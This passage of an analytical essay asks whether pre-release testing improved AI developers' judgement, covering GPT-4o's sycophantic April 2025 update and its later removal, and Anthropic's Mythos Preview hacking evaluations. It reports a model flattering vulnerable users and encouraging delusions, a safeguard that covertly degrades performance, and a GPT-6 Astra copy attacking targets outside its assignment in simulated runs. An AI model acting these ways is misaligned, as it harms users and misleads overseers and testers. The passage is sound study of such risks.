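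The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this kind of harm. It recorded what people liked at the time, and people like flattery. A larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely, but not whether the replies were good for them. An average rating can also hide serious problems among a few users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That would be seven people in a hypothetical trial of 10,000, too few to affect the average, but 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Many of them may have been ill already, but a model that encouraged their delusions could make them worse.

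The people most at risk from the April update were ordinary customers using ChatGPT as intended, but OpenAI's safety work had concentrated on malicious users. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet look for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2019, when it asked what malicious people would do with GPT-2.

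Some OpenAI employees had foreseen these effects. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's models, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some of the answers disturbed her. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account weakens any claim that nobody could have predicted these effects, though she did not predict how many people they would reach.

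The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters can't tell how many of these crises would have happened anyway. The April update cannot account for all of them, because it lasted only a few days. OpenAI then restored a version from March, which Altman had also complained was too sycophantic.

The quick withdrawal counts in favour of iterative deployment. But OpenAI noticed its mistake because users annoyed by the flattery complained, and those who believed ChatGPT's praise had no reason to report it.

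OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let staff block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It also admitted that it had expected the April update to be a subtle change and so had not announced it properly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, adds that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

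### Removing a model that people liked

Three months later, OpenAI made another mistake about the same model, this time by underestimating how much users would object to losing it. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice, and old conversations reopened with the nearest version of GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Users protested at once, and the next day Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. According to VentureBeat, he admitted that the launch had been "more bumpy than we hoped for". By 12 August all paying users had GPT-4o back.

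Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said OpenAI removed GPT-4o because users had repeatedly said they did not want to choose between models, and the vast majority of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only ever used the default. He denied that OpenAI was trying to save money. In Heath's interview, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Turley called the removal "a miss" and said the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o had surprised him.

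The staff were mostly right about what GPT-5 could do. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged it clearly better than earlier OpenAI models at coding and creative writing, and often faster. The company assumed that almost everyone would therefore welcome it, and did not consider that some people had formed a relationship with the old model. Asked at the dinner whether he had felt any grief at losing GPT-4o, Altman answered, "I had not an ounce of that." If most of his colleagues felt the same, they could not have learned much about the protesters from their own feelings.

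OpenAI did have other evidence that people could become attached to a chatbot. Days before the launch, it had published a post admitting that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. In late 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and some of them used pet names in their conversations. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that on 2 August about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for models that Anthropic had withdrawn. OpenAI knew about such attachment but had treated it mainly as a risk of using a chatbot, and seems not to have asked what would happen when it took the chatbot away.

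By some measures the launch was a success. Turley said ChatGPT's usage had gone up, and Altman said revenue from the API had roughly doubled within 48 hours. Most users had no strong feelings about GPT-4o, and OpenAI's forecast was accurate for them. As they had with ChatGPT's first testers in 2022, the staff paid attention to the average user and overlooked a small group who felt much more strongly.

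OpenAI predicted users' reaction better the second time it removed GPT-4o. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that it would retire the model on 13 February, said it knew that the loss would frustrate some users, and reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still mean several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes another revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI had learned about users' attachment from the first removal. It could have learned the same thing by testing GPT-5 before launch only if it had taken GPT-4o away from a trial group.

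Both of OpenAI's 2025 errors were about how people would react. In April, it assumed that a model was good for users because they approved of it, and in August it expected users to approve of a model because of its quality.

### Claude Mythos Preview

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to judge what criminals and hostile governments would do with a new ability, which was closer to the problem OpenAI had faced with GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

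Anthropic said it did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 large companies and organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It wrote that if such abilities spread, the damage "could be severe", but like OpenAI in 2019 it gave no probability or date.

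Outsiders could not check much of this at first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed and that Anthropic had not reported how many it had confirmed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that the company had published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. She thought withholding the model helped Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to test the company's claims.

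If a tool reports 1,000 flaws and 950 of them don't exist, engineers may spend more time checking these false positives than the tool saves them. Anthropic reported that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that this did not show how many false positives the unfiltered output contained.

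Anthropic published some of the missing figures six weeks later, in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, which covered scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and that 62.4 per cent deserved a high or critical rating.

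This partly answers Khlaaf. If the checked findings are typical, about one in ten of the most serious reports was false, which is low enough for the reports to be useful. But the figure excludes the roughly 17,000 findings that the model rated less serious, and it doesn't show how many flaws the model missed or whether an older tool would have found the ones it found.

About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record and counted 202 fixed findings in 113 projects. More findings had been withdrawn or found to be duplicates than had been fixed, so VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4 per cent of the findings were real. But a duplicate can still be a real flaw that someone else has already reported, so VulnCheck's count doesn't necessarily contradict the claim.

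### The simulated attack

The most useful outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

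Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Small improvements at each step can also greatly raise the success rate of a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had to get each one right, it would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to finish 30 per cent of its attacks, and at 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 attempts out of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

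The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. However, the model was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing, so an attacker who could afford more computing might do better.

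Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, later combined about 15 tests of hacking skill in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but they had suddenly received a lot of free computing to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same amount of computing.

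The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Only one of Mythos Preview's five findings was a genuine vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This was a hard test, because the maintainers had already fixed the easier flaws those tools found. Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

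| Question | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer publish on the first day? | Samples, scores on language tests and a list of possible abuses | Examples of real flaws, scores on hacking tests and a warning of severe damage |
| Who tested the dangerous ability? | A few university partners, over the following months | A government institute, software companies and security firms |
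| How close was the test to real harm? | Readers rated the credibility of fake news | A model attacked a simulated network without defenders |
| Were capable abusers already active? | OpenAI saw talk but no working tools | Google had caught a criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw |
| What could outsiders not check? | The full model's abilities | False alarms in the unfiltered output, and most of the unfixed flaws |

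The evidence about capability is much better than in 2019. OpenAI's partners could show that readers believed GPT-2's stories, but not that the stories changed anybody's mind, whereas testers can check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a browser. The evidence about motive is also better. *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (Reuters, 2026) reports Google's announcement in May that a major crime group was planning to exploit a flaw on a large scale.

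Even with these facts, damage is still hard to forecast. The security specialists Reuters interviewed mostly accepted that the model was an advance but thought governments had overreacted. One of them, an early user, said AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said criminals had become very good without AI and most threats still did not involve it. Critics made a similar argument in 2019, when they said propagandists could already write their own lies. The argument is weaker for hacking, because skilled hackers are scarcer than people who can write a false news story, and the early user agreed that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than older models.

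### Whether holding it back helped

A delay in releasing Mythos Preview had a clear purpose. Anthropic could report flaws to the people who maintained the affected programs, and each flaw they fixed was one fewer for later attackers to use. GPT-2's delay never had this purpose because, as EFF had objected, there was no company to notify and no fix to wait for.

Maintainers were slow to fix the serious flaws Anthropic reported in open-source programs. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of 530, or 14 per cent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called this strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic answered part of this criticism in its own update. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, many are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Publishing the details of unfixed flaws would also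 have helped attackers. But withholding them meant outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's word during the months when its warning had most influence.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview probably did some good, though less than the number of flaws suggests. The benefit depends on how long others would have taken to catch up. If Epoch's estimate is right and progress continues at the same rate, leading models in general would reach the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, seven months after the announcement. Some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already caught up and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch replied that GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview but not the version that Anthropic's partners were using.

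In its May update, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Less than three weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, alongside a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had said since April that it planned to release similar models once it could block their most dangerous output, so the question is whether its safeguards improved as much in those weeks as it implied.

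Outsiders have had difficulty checking whether tests before release improve developers' judgement. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the system card, in which Anthropic described its tests of the two models, overstated how far readers could verify its claims and understated how serious some declines in safety were. It also criticised a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on advanced tasks without clearly telling the user. Such a safeguard may hinder attackers, but it also misleads honest testers, who can't tell whether the model is unable to do a task or the safeguard is limiting it. The review found similar weaknesses in documents from OpenAI and Google.

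Four months after the release, it is too early to say how much harm Fable 5 has done. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, many other models were available, and investigators can take months to reconstruct a break-in. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic widened its programme for security professionals, who can now apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions. This suggests the company was still confident in controlled access, but it is weak evidence about the public model, because applicants have to qualify.

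OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* classed it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The AI Security Institute had tested an earlier copy without the full safeguards, which, according to The Next Web, attacked targets outside its assignment in about 29 per cent of simulated runs. As before, there was outside evidence of a dangerous ability, but nobody could yet measure what the restriction had achieved.

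| Model | Was the capability real? | Did restriction help? | Did harm follow wider release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, though the most convincing stories were hand-picked | Little sign that it did | OpenAI found no significant misuse, but could not see what skilled groups were doing |
| Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | Yes for exploiting flaws, less clearly for finding them | Probably, because defenders fixed some flaws first | Too early to judge |
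| GPT-6 Astra | Outside tests suggest so | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

A developer can be right about what its model can do but wrong about the effects of releasing it. Anthropic has shown that its model could do most of what the company claimed, but it will deserve credit for predicting misuse only if comparable models cause serious damage where defenders have not prepared.

### Which judgements testing improves

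Testing has most clearly improved developers' judgement of capability. In 2019 Lipton could only guess how many months GPT-2 was ahead of its rivals. Epoch could estimate this for Mythos Preview, with a margin of error, within about two months of its announcement. Such estimates also help developers judge how long they have before others build something similar, but not when criminals will begin to use it.

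Tests are less informative about misuse. They can show what an attacker could do with a model under certain conditions, and if the model fails at even an easy simulation of an attack, the developer has good reason to worry less. But if the model succeeds, the developer still doesn't know how many people will want to carry out such attacks, how well their targets will defend themselves or how quickly maintainers will fix their software.

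Tests before release predict uptake better for updates than for new kinds of product. An A/B test can predict quite well whether people will use a slightly different ChatGPT more often, because OpenAI already has hundreds of millions of users to try it on. It had no ChatGPT users to test on before the launch in November 2022, and a company launching an entirely new kind of product today would face much the same difficulty.

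Developers could learn more about effects on people than they usually do. OpenAI's month-long study with MIT found a link between heavy use and loneliness or distress that no quick rating would have revealed, though it could not show which caused the other. A month is also a long time to hold back a routine update. After April 2025, OpenAI could test for sycophancy because it knew to look for it. For effects that nobody has yet thought to measure, more testing of the usual kind makes developers more confident without improving their judgement.
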